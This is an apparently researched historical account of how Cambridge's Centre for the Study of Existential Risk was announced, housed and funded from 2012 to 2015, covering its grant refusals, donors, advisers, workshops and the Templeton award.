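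His point about viruses fairly criticized loose talk of extinction. Killing everybody is much harder than killing a great many people, and some of the dangers the founders listed were more plausible as global catastrophes than as existential risks. But past pandemics are better evidence about natural diseases than about diseases designed to be worse. His point about machines misses Price's argument, which doesn't require machines to be self-aware or to wish us harm.

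Brooks was more frightened of natural disasters. He expected a catastrophic supervolcano eruption within the next 100,000 years, with an ash cloud that would darken the earth for years, ruin harvests and kill billions. He wrote that asteroids large enough to have global effects strike perhaps twice in a million years, and that a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy the ozone layer once every few hundred million years.

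These risks are small per century, however. One eruption in 100,000 years is a chance of about 0.1 per cent per century, and two asteroids in a million years come to about 0.02 per cent. The risk from exploding stars is less than one in a million. Rees told Gladstone that an asteroid is no more likely to hit us now than it was to hit the Neanderthals, and that this is the first of the earth's 45 million centuries in which one species is the main source of danger. Brooks's figures support that view if human technology carries a risk of even 1 per cent this century. Nobody had measured that risk, though, so the founders could answer his statistics only with their own judgement.

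Brooks ended by complaining that projects like the one at Cambridge tended to focus on events that would mostly hurt rich Western countries, such as nuclear strikes on capitals or the loss of the electricity supply, while poorer places faced ruin from a climate problem they had done little to cause. He joked that islanders running a Tuvalu Project for Existential Risk might conclude that a small nuclear war among the major powers would solve their most pressing problem. In practice, the smoke from such a war might well ruin harvests far from the fighting. An event that killed everyone would kill the Tuvaluans too, but a centre that also studied lesser catastrophes would have to decide whose catastrophes came first, and the founders had not discussed this in their statement.

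### Announcing a centre that did not exist

In his LessWrong comment the day after the announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that CSER had published nothing because in practical terms it did not yet exist. It had no premises, staff or long-term funding, and the founders were still raising seed money. He called the publicity a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He also wrote that he was not officially involved, so Hebden's statement that he joined in November 2012 must be slightly wrong.

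Many readers would have expected the centre to open in 2013. Hui reported that the university planned to launch it that year, and the BBC ended its story by saying the same, "survival of the human race permitting". The founders' wording was more careful. In January 2013 Price was still describing himself as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre. When Hebden wrote about CSER in April 2015, it was still a network of people with no physical home for its research.

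Nine months after the launch, Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then the centre's acting manager, described what had happened since. Help from Oxford was probably the most valuable thing to follow the announcement. Price contacted FHI about joint grant applications, and they submitted the first in January 2013. More eminent advisers also joined, including Stephen Hawking. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not claim that the press coverage had caused any of this, and Bostrom had been involved since the spring. Still, it is easier to ask a busy scientist to back a project he has already read about in the newspaper. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it was good that the term "existential risk" had reached the public, even in stories about killer robots.

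The publicity does not seem to have brought in much money at first. The seed funding came from Tallinn, whose support did not depend on press coverage.

Much of the difficulty with announcing early was that all three founders had other commitments and could not work on CSER full time. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that progress had been a little slow, and people kept asking what had become of the centre they had read about. Replying to readers under the LessWrong copy of his report, *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, he said that Price and Rees's work had included contacting advisers, negotiating with the university, meeting funders, writing applications and talking to the media. Tallinn had been helping to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think that two senior professors should also be staffing the general email account.

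One of those readers found it strange that the organisers did not give their own money or time, and complained of seeing more "fighting for funds" than work on the risks themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that they were giving both. He wrote that Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre, and that Tallinn was already supporting several other organisations. He added that a centre probably looks more reputable when respected academic funders pay for it than when its founders do.

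## Seed money and failed grant applications, 2013 to 2014

After the publicity of November 2012, CSER was well known but could not pay a researcher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre from 2013, told Hebden that people wrongly imagine a university "just gives you money" if a centre has famous founders. Over the next two years the founders applied to public research councils, which could have paid for a whole team but turned them down. Meanwhile, private donors paid for the preparations.

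### Help from Oxford

Price had proposed to FHI, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, that it and CSER apply together for money to fund CSER's first research programmes and joint work by researchers from both places.

FHI might have been wary of a second centre asking the same few funders for money. Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, told the American charity evaluator GiveWell of only five organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk, including CSER (*A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013). He knew of no major philanthropist who gave money to reduce catastrophic risks mainly for the sake of future generations.

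Even so, FHI gave founding CSER the highest priority. In his August 2013 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that FHI expected the centre's research to be valuable in itself. FHI also thought that a prominent centre at Cambridge would improve the whole field's reputation, and that academics as eminent as Price and Martin Rees could influence policy and public opinion. FHI could not easily have gained such standing alone. With only one institute at one university, the subject could look like Bostrom's personal interest.

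The joint bids would also have helped FHI more directly by funding some of its own work. Its academic grants often pulled its research towards the funders' interests, but a large grant for existential risk would have let its researchers do the work they cared about most.

One reader of the update looked forward to competition between "the greatest university in the world and another university", without saying which was the greatest. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that, having ties to both, he no longer knew whom he could safely support in the annual water polo and tiddlywinks matches.

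Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably FHI's most useful contribution to CSER. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he trained as a geneticist and received a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin in 2012. He had managed a research programme on future technology at Oxford since September 2011. In January 2013 he moved into grants and fundraising, just as FHI and CSER submitted their first joint application.

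### "A New Science of Existential Risk"

They sent that application to the European Research Council, an EU research funder. They proposed a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with enough money to hire CSER's first research team. The four principal investigators, who would lead the project and answer for it to the funder, were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who had worked on what people owe to later generations.

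Ó hÉigeartaigh did not name the scheme in his update, but it was almost certainly the Synergy Grant, a pilot scheme for groups of two to four principal investigators, since the council's other main grants went to individuals. The date also fits. University of Lincoln's *ERC Synergy Grants Guide for Applicants for 2013 call published* (2012) gives the deadline as 10 January 2013. If this was the scheme, Price and FHI had at most 46 days after the announcement to write the application, including Christmas. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also organising a large conference on artificial general intelligence that December.

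The applicants did not publish the sum they asked for. A Synergy Grant could be worth up to €15 million over six years, and proportionally less for a shorter project, according to *ERC Synergy Grants 13 frontier research projects to get 150 million*, the news site L24's copy of the official announcement. They could therefore have requested at most €12.5 million for five years.

The European Research Council chose the winners in two steps, which it outlined in *ERC Synergy Grant Panel 2013*. First, two panels read the proposals in the physical sciences and engineering, two read those in the life sciences, and one read those in the social sciences and humanities. A new panel of 22 members, including the chairs of the first five panels, then compared the remaining proposals and made the final decision. A proposal about the future of humanity therefore had to compete directly with proposals from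 the physical and life sciences. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted two rounds and then a final one, perhaps because he treated part of the second step as a separate round.

Under the rules the European Research Council had published for the previous year's competition, reviewers judged the investigators and the project together, on excellence alone. This suited CSER in one respect, because few groups had more distinguished investigators. The project was harder to assess. CSER's founders usually argued that the subject mattered because so much was at stake, but under these rules that argument could help them only if the panel thought the subject's importance made for better research. The title also described a new science, so the panel had few earlier results by which to judge whether the plan would work.

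The European Research Council received 449 applications in this round, evaluated 427 and funded 13, or 3 per cent, according to its *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2013* (2014). The average grant was worth €11.5 million, so a 3 per cent chance of one was worth about €350,000 on average. By that measure, a few weeks of work on an application was a good investment. However, CSER needed somebody to run it whatever the council decided, and it could not rely on such an unlikely grant to pay a salary.

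By August 2013 the application had passed the first two rounds. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the final decision at the end of the year, and wrote that CSER could hire a full research team the following spring if it won.

### What Jaan Tallinn's gift paid for

Tallinn's seed donation kept the project going in the meantime. It paid for a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for writing grant applications and raising money. The University of Cambridge's donor page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, confirms that CSER began with a "generous donation" from him but does not give the amount.

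Part of the money went to FHI to release Ó hÉigeartaigh from some of his work there. FHI planned to hire part-time staff to take over some of his Oxford duties and help with CSER's work. In August 2013 he became CSER's acting manager under the guidance of the three founders, with CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, as host. He expected to do the job for six to twelve months.

This gave CSER an experienced manager without a search or a long contract, but he had many other duties. In September 2013, FHI made him its senior academic manager, in effect a deputy director. By the following spring he was responsible for CSER, FHI's core research and two related Oxford programmes, according to his job titles in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014). By his own account, FHI grew from five full-time staff to sixteen between 2011 and 2015,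 and he oversaw much of that growth. Shulman told GiveWell in September 2013 that CSER shared its only employee with FHI, but had other people in mind for when it had money.

The only published figure for Tallinn's donation comes from Popular Science, which in 2018 put his "initial outlay" at close to $200,000. The magazine's writer had interviewed Tallinn, so the figure may well have come from him, but neither CSER nor the university has confirmed it. The magazine also dated the outlay to 2012, which is doubtful, since the founders were still raising seed money late that November. The writer may have given the year the centre was founded instead.

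Tallinn's gift of $200,000 was worth about £125,000 at the time. In September 2013 FHI was spending $1.1 million a year and had the equivalent of twelve full-time staff, or about $92,000 per person, including conferences and Oxford's overhead charges. At that rate, the gift would have paid for roughly two people for a year, and a team of five for five years would have cost around $2.3 million. The gift could therefore cover a part-time manager and some events, but not a research programme.

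### Who should pay for the centre?

The LessWrong reader who complained that CSER's organisers should give their own money or time gave as one reason that the most notable work on existential risk had appeared without any visible funding. The reader's examples were the articles of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the claim were true, raising money would be a distraction.

Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Bostrom's work had visible but flexible funding from the Oxford Martin School. He would not speak for Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky worked for a charity funded by donations, some of them from Tallinn. The examples suggest that flexible money is especially useful, not that researchers can do without money. Neither man had needed to persuade a research council to back each article before he wrote it.

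Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that he should handle forms and university bureaucracy while Price and Rees made connections that he could not. He thought that if the founders gave up their other posts to do routine work, they would lose the influence and earning power that made them useful to CSER. He also planned to reduce Tallinn's work on the website. This division of labour was sensible for a centre whose main asset was its founders' reputations, but it limited CSER's progress to what one part-time manager could get done. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's charity, offered to direct some of its volunteers to CSER's tasks.

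Ó hÉigeartaigh also had a point that outside academic money brings credibility. Unlike a founder's gift, which shows that the founder believes in the project, a research council's grant shows that scholars with no stake in it preferred it to other proposals. This mattered to CSER's founders, who were worried about seeming flaky.

But outside money has drawbacks. Shulman told GiveWell that repeated applications took up FHI's time and staff, apart from the way grants could change its research. Grant decisions also take a long time, and CSER waited most of a year for the European one. If Tallinn's donation was as large as Popular Science reported, CSER could have used it to pay a researcher or two in 2013, but it would then have had less money for seeking its next grant.

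It is also hard to say how much more Tallinn could have given. By 2018, according to Popular Science, he had given FHI more than $310,000. Together with his reported gifts to Yudkowsky's charity and CSER, that comes to a little over $1.1 million, less than a tenth of an average Synergy Grant. This total covers only what he chose to give three of the eleven organisations he supported, so it is not a measure of what he could afford. Giving at that level could have kept a small centre going but could not have paid for the programme in the European application.

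The founders hoped that spending a little money on preparation would bring in much more. On his curriculum vitae, Ó hÉigeartaigh says he led successful fundraising worth more than £6 million after January 2013. That total includes money for Oxford as well as Cambridge, and came from industry and private donors as well as academic grants. The approach seems to have worked eventually, but the first results were discouraging.

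### Two refusals

On 18 December 2013 the council announced the thirteen winners of the Synergy competition (European Commission, 2013), and "A New Science of Existential Risk" was not among them. CSER said on its website that the proposal had been "highly ranked" but had failed in the final round.

When a LessWrong reader asked how the application had gone, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that it had always been a long shot and that the applicants had wanted a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. This is the applicants' explanation. Neither the reviewers nor CSER published the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel disliked the subject, found faults in the plan or just preferred thirteen other projects.

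The list of winners gives his explanation some support. One team planned to make the first picture of a black hole, and others wanted to study Arctic sea ice, the effects of phosphorus shortages or the privacy of internet users. Only two of the thirteen projects were clearly in the social sciences or humanities. The council strongly encouraged work across disciplines, and several winners did it, so this was not an obstacle in itself. But most of the winners were extending established fields, with known methods and a fairly clear idea of what they would produce, while CSER and FHI were proposing to create a new field.

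The size of the request is a weaker explanation, since every group in the competition could ask for up to €15 million. Size mattered mainly because grants that large are few, which made the competition severe.

Inexperience may have hurt the application as well. The European Research Council reported that nine of the thirteen winning proposals in 2013 were resubmissions from the 2012 competition, in which it had funded 11 of 697 evaluated proposals. Price and FHI's proposal was new, and they had put it together in a few weeks. Normally they could have revised it and tried again, but the council held no Synergy competition in 2014 while it reviewed the pilot. Some countries had their own schemes for applicants who scored well with the council but did not get its money. The council's list of these countries included Ireland and Finland but not Britain.

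The council did later fund work on the subject, awarding Bostrom €2 million in August 2015 for research on decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The award was an Advanced Grant, which is for established individual researchers. About 12 per cent of the proposals evaluated for that scheme in 2013 had succeeded. The Future of Humanity Institute said the project would use decision theory and moral philosophy to improve on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a possibly dangerous activity until science has settled the doubts about it. The case studies were geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence.

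Bostrom's success suggests that the council did not find existential risk too strange to fund when a single philosopher proposed to study it with the tools of his own discipline. This fits both parts of Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation, since Bostrom's project was much cheaper than the first and much closer to a traditional discipline. But it was a different application, judged by different people two years later, so the comparison doesn't show why the first one failed. The money went to Oxford, and CSER gained nothing directly.

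In the same reply, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned a second refusal. In the autumn of 2013, he and his colleagues had applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder. He said that this application was also highly ranked, but he did not give its title or the sum it requested. The council usually sends each application to academic reviewers, lets the applicants respond to their comments, and has a panel rank the applications against one another. It then funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out, so a highly ranked application can still get nothing, as apparently happened here. British humanities grants are generally far smaller than Synergy Grants, so the refusal is unlikely to have been due to an enormous request.

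He thought both applications would provide good material for later ones. Applicants spend much of their effort choosing research questions, dividing up the work and persuading senior academics to take part, and the councils' refusals did not undo any of that. The European bid, for instance, had brought Dasgupta into the project. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected several private foundations to be more open to this kind of research and planned to apply to them early in 2014.

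### The sponsors of 2014

CSER announced two new sponsors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, in the same notice that reported the European refusal. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Wage had also helped establish The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give money to fight extreme poverty. CSER said he supported whatever causes his research suggested were the most important in the world.

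Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York group that invests in young companies, and chaired the advisory council of Yale's institute for entrepreneurs. She had worked with Cambridge's development office, which raises money for the university. That suggests CSER found her through the university's contacts, while Wage probably came to it through the effective altruists who had been advising it.

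CSER did not say how much either donor gave. Their money was for workshops and lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, building a network of researchers, and communicating with the media over the coming year. Tallinn's gift had paid for nearly the same things, so more than a year after its launch CSER was still raising seed money, though no longer all of it from a founder.

Some of the preparations produced results. According to Hebden, the German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013. In September 2014 CSER helped to organise a one-day meeting on extreme technological risks, where its advisers met German policymakers and the leaders of the country's main research networks to discuss artificial intelligence, biotechnology and ways of spotting new dangers early. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote a case study on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the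 British government's chief scientific adviser. CSER could do this work without a research team because the work mostly required contacts and a few people's time.

Apparently not long before the German meeting, Ó hÉigeartaigh, posting as sean o h, wrote on LessWrong that CSER seemed to have won its first foundation grant. He was still waiting for the letter with the terms, so he could not yet say what CSER would be able to do with the money. He and his colleagues were also finishing an application for a considerably larger grant.

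Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's executive director in October 2014, about fourteen months after taking over as acting manager. He kept his job at FHI until April 2015.

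## How the centre gained a place in the university, 2013 to 2014

CSER found a home at Cambridge in the summer of 2013, while the European Research Council was still considering its application. In August, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the centre could now be officially established because CRASSH would host it and provide logistical support.

The founders had probably decided by July 2013 to place CSER within CRASSH under Ó hÉigeartaigh's management. Their web page, dated that month and signed with their initials, already described this arrangement. The author of a religious blog posted a copy of the page, *The Cambridge Centre For The Study Of Existential Risk* (2013), that September.

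CRASSH hosted CSER, and CRASSH's agreement may have been all that CSER needed. Neither the founders nor Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned a vote or named the person or committee that had approved the arrangement. Nor did they claim that the university had given CSER its own place in the ordinances, as it had the Centre of African Studies.

### What CRASSH provided

CRASSH was founded in 2001 and hosts research that crosses faculty boundaries. Its other projects have included one on conspiracy and democracy and another on pictures of a plague pandemic. This humanities centre was a plausible home for people worried about viruses and computers because no science department obviously covered all of the founders' subjects, and Price, the only founder who then held a Cambridge chair, was a philosopher.

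CRASSH helped to organise and record CSER's first public lecture, and the audience went on to drinks in the CRASSH building. CSER also held a seminar there in February 2015, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk Seminar Series*. But CRASSH did not pay for research.

CSER's manager was not on Cambridge's payroll until April 2015, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of research.

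On these terms Cambridge risked very little money, but it lent CSER its name, which was probably worth more to the founders than the rooms. Tallinn told the tenth-anniversary panel that the field's reputation had greatly improved, and CSER attributed this partly to having a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title.

Rees told the same panel that Cambridge could bring experts together and make government policy more scientifically rigorous, and that as arguably the top science university in Europe it had a duty to the public to help. That is a good reason to advise governments, but it isn't specific to existential risk, and Cambridge already had a centre for science and policy.

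### Officials in London and Berlin

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) puts Cambridge researchers in touch with people in government. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to help CSER make such contacts, and perhaps to co-host and help publicise events. CSaP's founding director, David Cleevely, and its executive director, Robert Doubleday, were both CSER advisers.

At least one of CSaP's introductions brought CSER support from the British government. Kenan Poleo met CSER through a CSaP fellowship that brings officials to Cambridge to meet academics. In a testimonial for CSaP, Price wrote that the meeting had won CSER the support of the Foreign Office's Science and Innovation Network, which promotes British scientific links abroad. The network took part in CSER's workshop in Berlin and invited some of the participants to its own event on biotechnology. Price called its support "vital",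 though people tend to be generous in testimonials. CSaP's introduction did not begin the German connection, since the Germans had approached CSER themselves.

The German foreign ministry was to host the Berlin workshop on 19 September 2014, together with the ministries for research and defence. CSER (2014) announced the day before that ten of its academics and advisers would speak. They included all three founders, as well as Nick Bostrom, the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland, the leading Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Tim Lewens, a philosopher who became CRASSH's deputy director that year. The German participants included people from the Max Planck Society, which runs much of the country's basic research, and the Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency. The programme covered AI, biotechnology, research on pathogens, and ways to analyse unlikely events with enormous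 consequences.

The German government paid for the workshop and for its own participants' travel. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer and software engineer, paid for the CSER academics' flights and hotels, and CSER said that the workshop could not have taken place without him. CSER brought ten speakers to the foreign ministry but apparently could not pay for their flights itself.

According to Hebden, this workshop led to two more, one on managing risk in biotechnology and one, in December 2014, on research into how flu spreads. She names Volkswagen as host of the flu workshop, probably meaning the Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder that had sent senior staff to Berlin.

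In Britain, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed their case study on existential risk to the *Annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Advisor 2014* (Walport, 2014), whose theme was that risk from innovation should be managed rather than avoided. This theme suited CSER, whose founders did not want to seem hostile to technology in a university full of people developing it. Rees told Hebden that they wanted "more and better-directed technology".

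### Twenty-six advisers

The July 2013 web page listed 24 advisers, thirteen at Cambridge and eleven elsewhere. Only two of the thirteen were philosophers. The others included:

- Partha Dasgupta, the economist who had joined the European bid
- William Sutherland, a professor of conservation biology
- David Spiegelhalter, a statistician with a chair in the public understanding of risk
- Susan Owens, a professor of environment and policy
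- Stephen Hawking
- Hermann Hauser, a technology investor

The Cambridge list included a computer scientist, Sean Holden, but nobody whose title suggested work on viruses or bacteria, even though Rees feared engineered diseases most. The outside advisers partly filled this gap. George Church of Harvard was a leading geneticist, and Robert May, a zoologist and former president of the Royal Society, had modelled the spread of infections.

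The centre had 26 advisers by March 2014, according to Whitehead's South China Morning Post article *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. She called them all scientists, though the list included several philosophers, a law professor and an investor, and she took their calibre as a sign of how seriously people were treating the subject. Elon Musk was on the list by about September, when the University of Auckland blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* named him alongside Hawking.

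Dasgupta, one of the advisers, came to chair CSER's management committee. He and another adviser, Sutherland, also seem to have changed what the centre studied. The founders had not named biodiversity loss among the dangers on their web page. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation a few years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as one of CSER's concerns and said that Dasgupta and Sutherland had guided the centre on it.

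Some of what CSER's advisers did is harder to credit to the centre. In May 2014 Dasgupta helped to organise a workshop with the Vatican's academy of sciences, and afterwards he urged the Pope to talk about climate change in his speeches. The University of Cambridge counted this among CSER's achievements in its case study, and traced the workshop's influence through a Vatican report to the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. But CSER had no research team at the time of the workshop, and Dasgupta had worked on environmental economics for decades. The university also had a reason to be generous about CSER's role, since British universities' public funding depends partly on how assessors rate such case studies.

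### The first lectures and seminars

CSER held its first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", on 26 February 2014, with Price, Rees and Tallinn as speakers. CRASSH (2014) advertised it as free and open to everyone, and CSER (2014) reported that over 300 people came. The co-hosts were the Cambridge branches of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Both groups are part of the effective altruism movement, so some of the audience was probably already sympathetic to the centre's concerns.

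Price also took the subject to other academics, probably in the same month, when he led a workshop at Arizona State University called "Towards A New Science of Existential Risk", almost the title of the failed European application. According to CSER, which co-sponsored it, the participants were to discuss what sort of science could make sense of such threats. They were also to consider universities' own role in developing the technologies in question, an awkward subject for any university that hosts a centre like CSER.

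A monthly seminar series followed in January 2015. University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), a collection of recordings, includes these talks from the first half of that year, the last two of them public lectures:

| Date in 2015 | Speaker | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Marc Lipsitch (Harvard), with Derek Smith (Cambridge) replying | Experiments that could make viruses more dangerous |
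| 20 February | Murray Shanahan (Imperial College London) | "Minds Like Ours: An Approach To AI Risk" |
| 24 April | Toby Ord (Oxford) | "Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?" |
| 15 May | Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | "The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence" |
| 19 June | Margaret Boden (Sussex) | "Human-level AI: Is It Looming or Illusory?" |

Shanahan, Russell and Boden were all CSER advisers, so the board also gave the centre a supply of speakers.

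The January seminar dealt with a dispute then dividing biologists. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, multiplied the small chance that such a virus would escape and cause a pandemic by the number of people it might kill. He estimated an average of at least 2,000 deaths for each year that a laboratory did such work. He told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his figure were wrong by a factor of 1,000, which would still mean two deaths a year per laboratory.

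Smith, who co-wrote one of the bird flu studies, replied that nobody could prepare sensibly without such research, because it could show which mutations to watch for, how well vaccines would work and whether governments should spend millions on antiviral drugs or on culling poultry. In Hebden's account, Smith did not estimate how many lives this knowledge would save, which makes the two men's positions hard to compare. Still, unlike the robot headlines of 2012, the debate gave CSER a real disagreement about a present danger, between scientists who understood the experiments.

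Ord's subject was whether natural or human causes were more likely to wipe us out. In the abstract, which Robinson circulated as the series administrator, Ord put the chance of extinction from natural causes at less than 1 per cent a century, and probably less than 0.1 per cent. He planned to argue that the risk from human causes was at least ten times as large. That argument required a lower bound on the human risk, though he admitted that upper and lower bounds were very difficult to set.

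### The argument about reputation

Price believed that the subject's poor reputation was itself dangerous. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalled telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that people regarded some of the issues as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going without attention as a result. From then on the founders thought of CSER as a "reputational counterweight". They meant to use Cambridge's standing and their supporters' to move neglected dangers away from the fringes and help determine which needed attention.

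Like Price's case for preparing early against AI, this plan assumes that dismissing a real danger does far more harm than investigating an imaginary one. Price accepted that most fringe ideas never prove right and that scientists usually come to accept the good ones. But that can take a long time, and a catastrophe might come first. He gave the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, whom other scientists ridiculed before they won a Nobel prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Patients presumably waited longer than necessary for better treatment. Price asked readers to imagine a similar delay when the person being ridiculed had noticed a new way to cause a pandemic.

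In an essay of December 2015, Price described how a subject can fall into a "reputation trap". Once it has a bad name, anyone who takes it seriously risks getting one too, so respectable scientists stay away. People already working on it cannot restore its reputation, because respected scientists will not look at their evidence. Price argued that the trap explains why scientists ignore a claim but gives no reason to think the claim is false.

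His main example was cold fusion, the supposed production of energy by nuclear reactions at or near room temperature. Most physicists rejected it after other laboratories failed to reproduce results two chemists had announced in 1989. Price argued that such failures are always provisional, so scientists should look at later experiments reported as successful. He added that the physicists he had asked thought cold fusion highly unlikely but not impossible.

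The example risked damaging CSER's own reputation by associating the centre with a doubtful subject. Price wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. In 2011 Price had bet a physicist friend a dinner that Rossi's claim was more likely to hold up than a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had reported them, but the result turned out to be an error caused by a loose optical lead. Physicists in general have not accepted Rossi's claim either. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a Why Evolution Is True post about Price's essay, likened cold fusion's standing to that of alien abductions and Bigfoot, and noted his position at CSER.

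Nobody has time to check every far-fetched claim, and dismissing those with a bad reputation is a quick, rough method that is usually right. The size of the possible loss is not enough to decide which claims deserve an exception, so Price's argument gives a university little help in choosing how many neglected dangers to fund, or when to stop. Price also wanted CSER to find out which risks could "safely be left on the sidelines", so a fair test would be whether it ever dropped one after studying it.

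By April 2015 Price thought the plan was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Attitudes had changed, but Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in the meantime, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind had also voiced concerns, so it is hard to say how much CSER contributed. The subject did not become respectable everywhere. Eight years later Price and Connelly (2023) wrote *Nature and the Machines* in reply to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that contrasted stories of AI doomsday with "serious discussion about actual risks".

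People inside the university also had doubts. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist from a Cambridge laboratory, became one of CSER's earliest postdoctoral researchers. She told the anniversary panel that in her first week the press ran an article about "supermen saving the world" and a list of the top ten risks, neither of which resembled the rigorous discussions she was hearing at work. She worried that people would dismiss CSER as doom-mongering or a vanity project, perhaps "another way for Martin to publish books". Years later, she said that the field had become much more serious and that its researchers now worked with scientists instead of pointing at them and calling them a risk. Rees himself had acknowledged, in an article that CSER lists on its website, that some of the scenarios might be science fiction but that others might be "disquietingly real".

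The famous advisers could answer only some of these doubts. The support of Hawking, Dasgupta and May suggested that cranks were not the only people worried about extinction, but it was poor evidence about the quality of research that nobody had yet done. Joining the board may have taken very little of an adviser's time, and outsiders could not know who had declined. Hawking's work on black holes did not qualify him to judge a forecast about AI. The two research councils, whose reviewers had an actual plan to assess, had turned CSER down. Even expertise in the right field might not have been enough. Price wrote in his New York Times essay that the Cambridge zoologist who doubted the danger from AI had admitted he was no expert, and had added that in many areas even experts do little better than chance.

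## The grants of 2015

In the 2014 notice that reported the European refusal, CSER said it had several promising grants in view and hoped to announce progress later that year. Most of it came in 2015. Between April and December, the centre advertised for its first researchers, shared a grant with Oxford and began a three-year project of its own. Its two leaders also won £10 million for a different centre.

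### Managing Extreme Technological Risk

The largest known award to CSER itself came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities that the investor John Templeton set up. According to the foundation's public record of the grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the University of Cambridge received $2,744,668 for a project that Price was to direct from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018.

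That was about £1.8 million at the time, nearly fourteen times the $200,000 that Tallinn reportedly gave to start the centre. It came to about $915,000 a year, a little less than FHI's total spending in 2013.

The project description on the foundation's website uses "we", so Price and his colleagues presumably wrote it. They gave two reasons for worrying about new technology. It might put the power to do catastrophic harm into "dangerously few human hands", which was Rees's fear about engineered diseases. AI might also take that power out of human hands altogether, which was Price's fear. They thought the risks were hard to assess because scientists had given them little serious attention, and that people would have to deal with such risks for as long as technology kept becoming more powerful.

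The project was to begin with "a preliminary model" of the components needed to study and manage extreme technological risk. The researchers would then put parts of the model into practice and use their successes and failures to improve it. The description does not name the components, but CSER's job advertisements that spring mentioned methods for identifying, assessing and reducing such risks. In a hypothetical case, the researchers could have asked biologists to list worrying new techniques, ranked the techniques by potential harm, and then worked with laboratories on rules for the worst. If the list had run to a hundred techniques and nobody could agree on a ranking, the researchers would have learned that their way of assessing risks needed more work.

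This was a sensible way to start in a field without established methods, and it committed CSER to less than a finished theory would have. But it had the same limit as Rees's case for a centre. The researchers could find out whether laboratories adopted their rules or officials read their reports, but not whether they had made a catastrophe less likely, so most of the successes and failures they could learn from were procedural. Price and his colleagues still hoped that the work would "substantially reduce the long-term risk" of technology wiping out humanity.

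They promised scientific papers, best practices for reducing the risks, and a much larger community of academics, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. CSER had to spend the restricted grant on these things. The public record doesn't show how much went to salaries, events or the university's overheads. The foundation filed the award under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests it did not fit neatly into any of the foundation's main subjects.

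The Templeton World Charity Foundation was apparently satisfied, because it later paid for a further project under Rees's direction. In its description of the new project, the foundation called the 2015 one a successful "pilot project". The new project was meant to provide the basis for a rigorous science of global risk, which implies that the pilot had not done so. Applicants tend to describe their last grant as a success when they ask for another, so the renewal is better evidence of the foundation's satisfaction than the description is.

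### A two-year project with no named funder

CSER was already recruiting for another project six months before the Templeton grant began. On 6 April 2015 it published an advertisement, *Postdoctoral researcher*, for a job on "Towards a science of extreme technological risk", a two-year project led by Price and managed by Ó hÉigeartaigh. They hoped to appoint up to four postdoctoral researchers, to start that autumn.

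The two-year project resembled the Templeton project in title and aims, but it was a year shorter, so it was probably a separate award. CSER divided its research into general methods for managing extreme technological risks and studies of particular dangers, such as synthetic biology, virus research, geoengineering and biodiversity loss. The project fell mainly under the general methods. Shortly before CSER interviewed its candidates, Ó hÉigeartaigh told The National for *Real guardians of the galaxy* that one of the first tasks would be "horizon scanning", a search for risks that were overlooked or still some way off.

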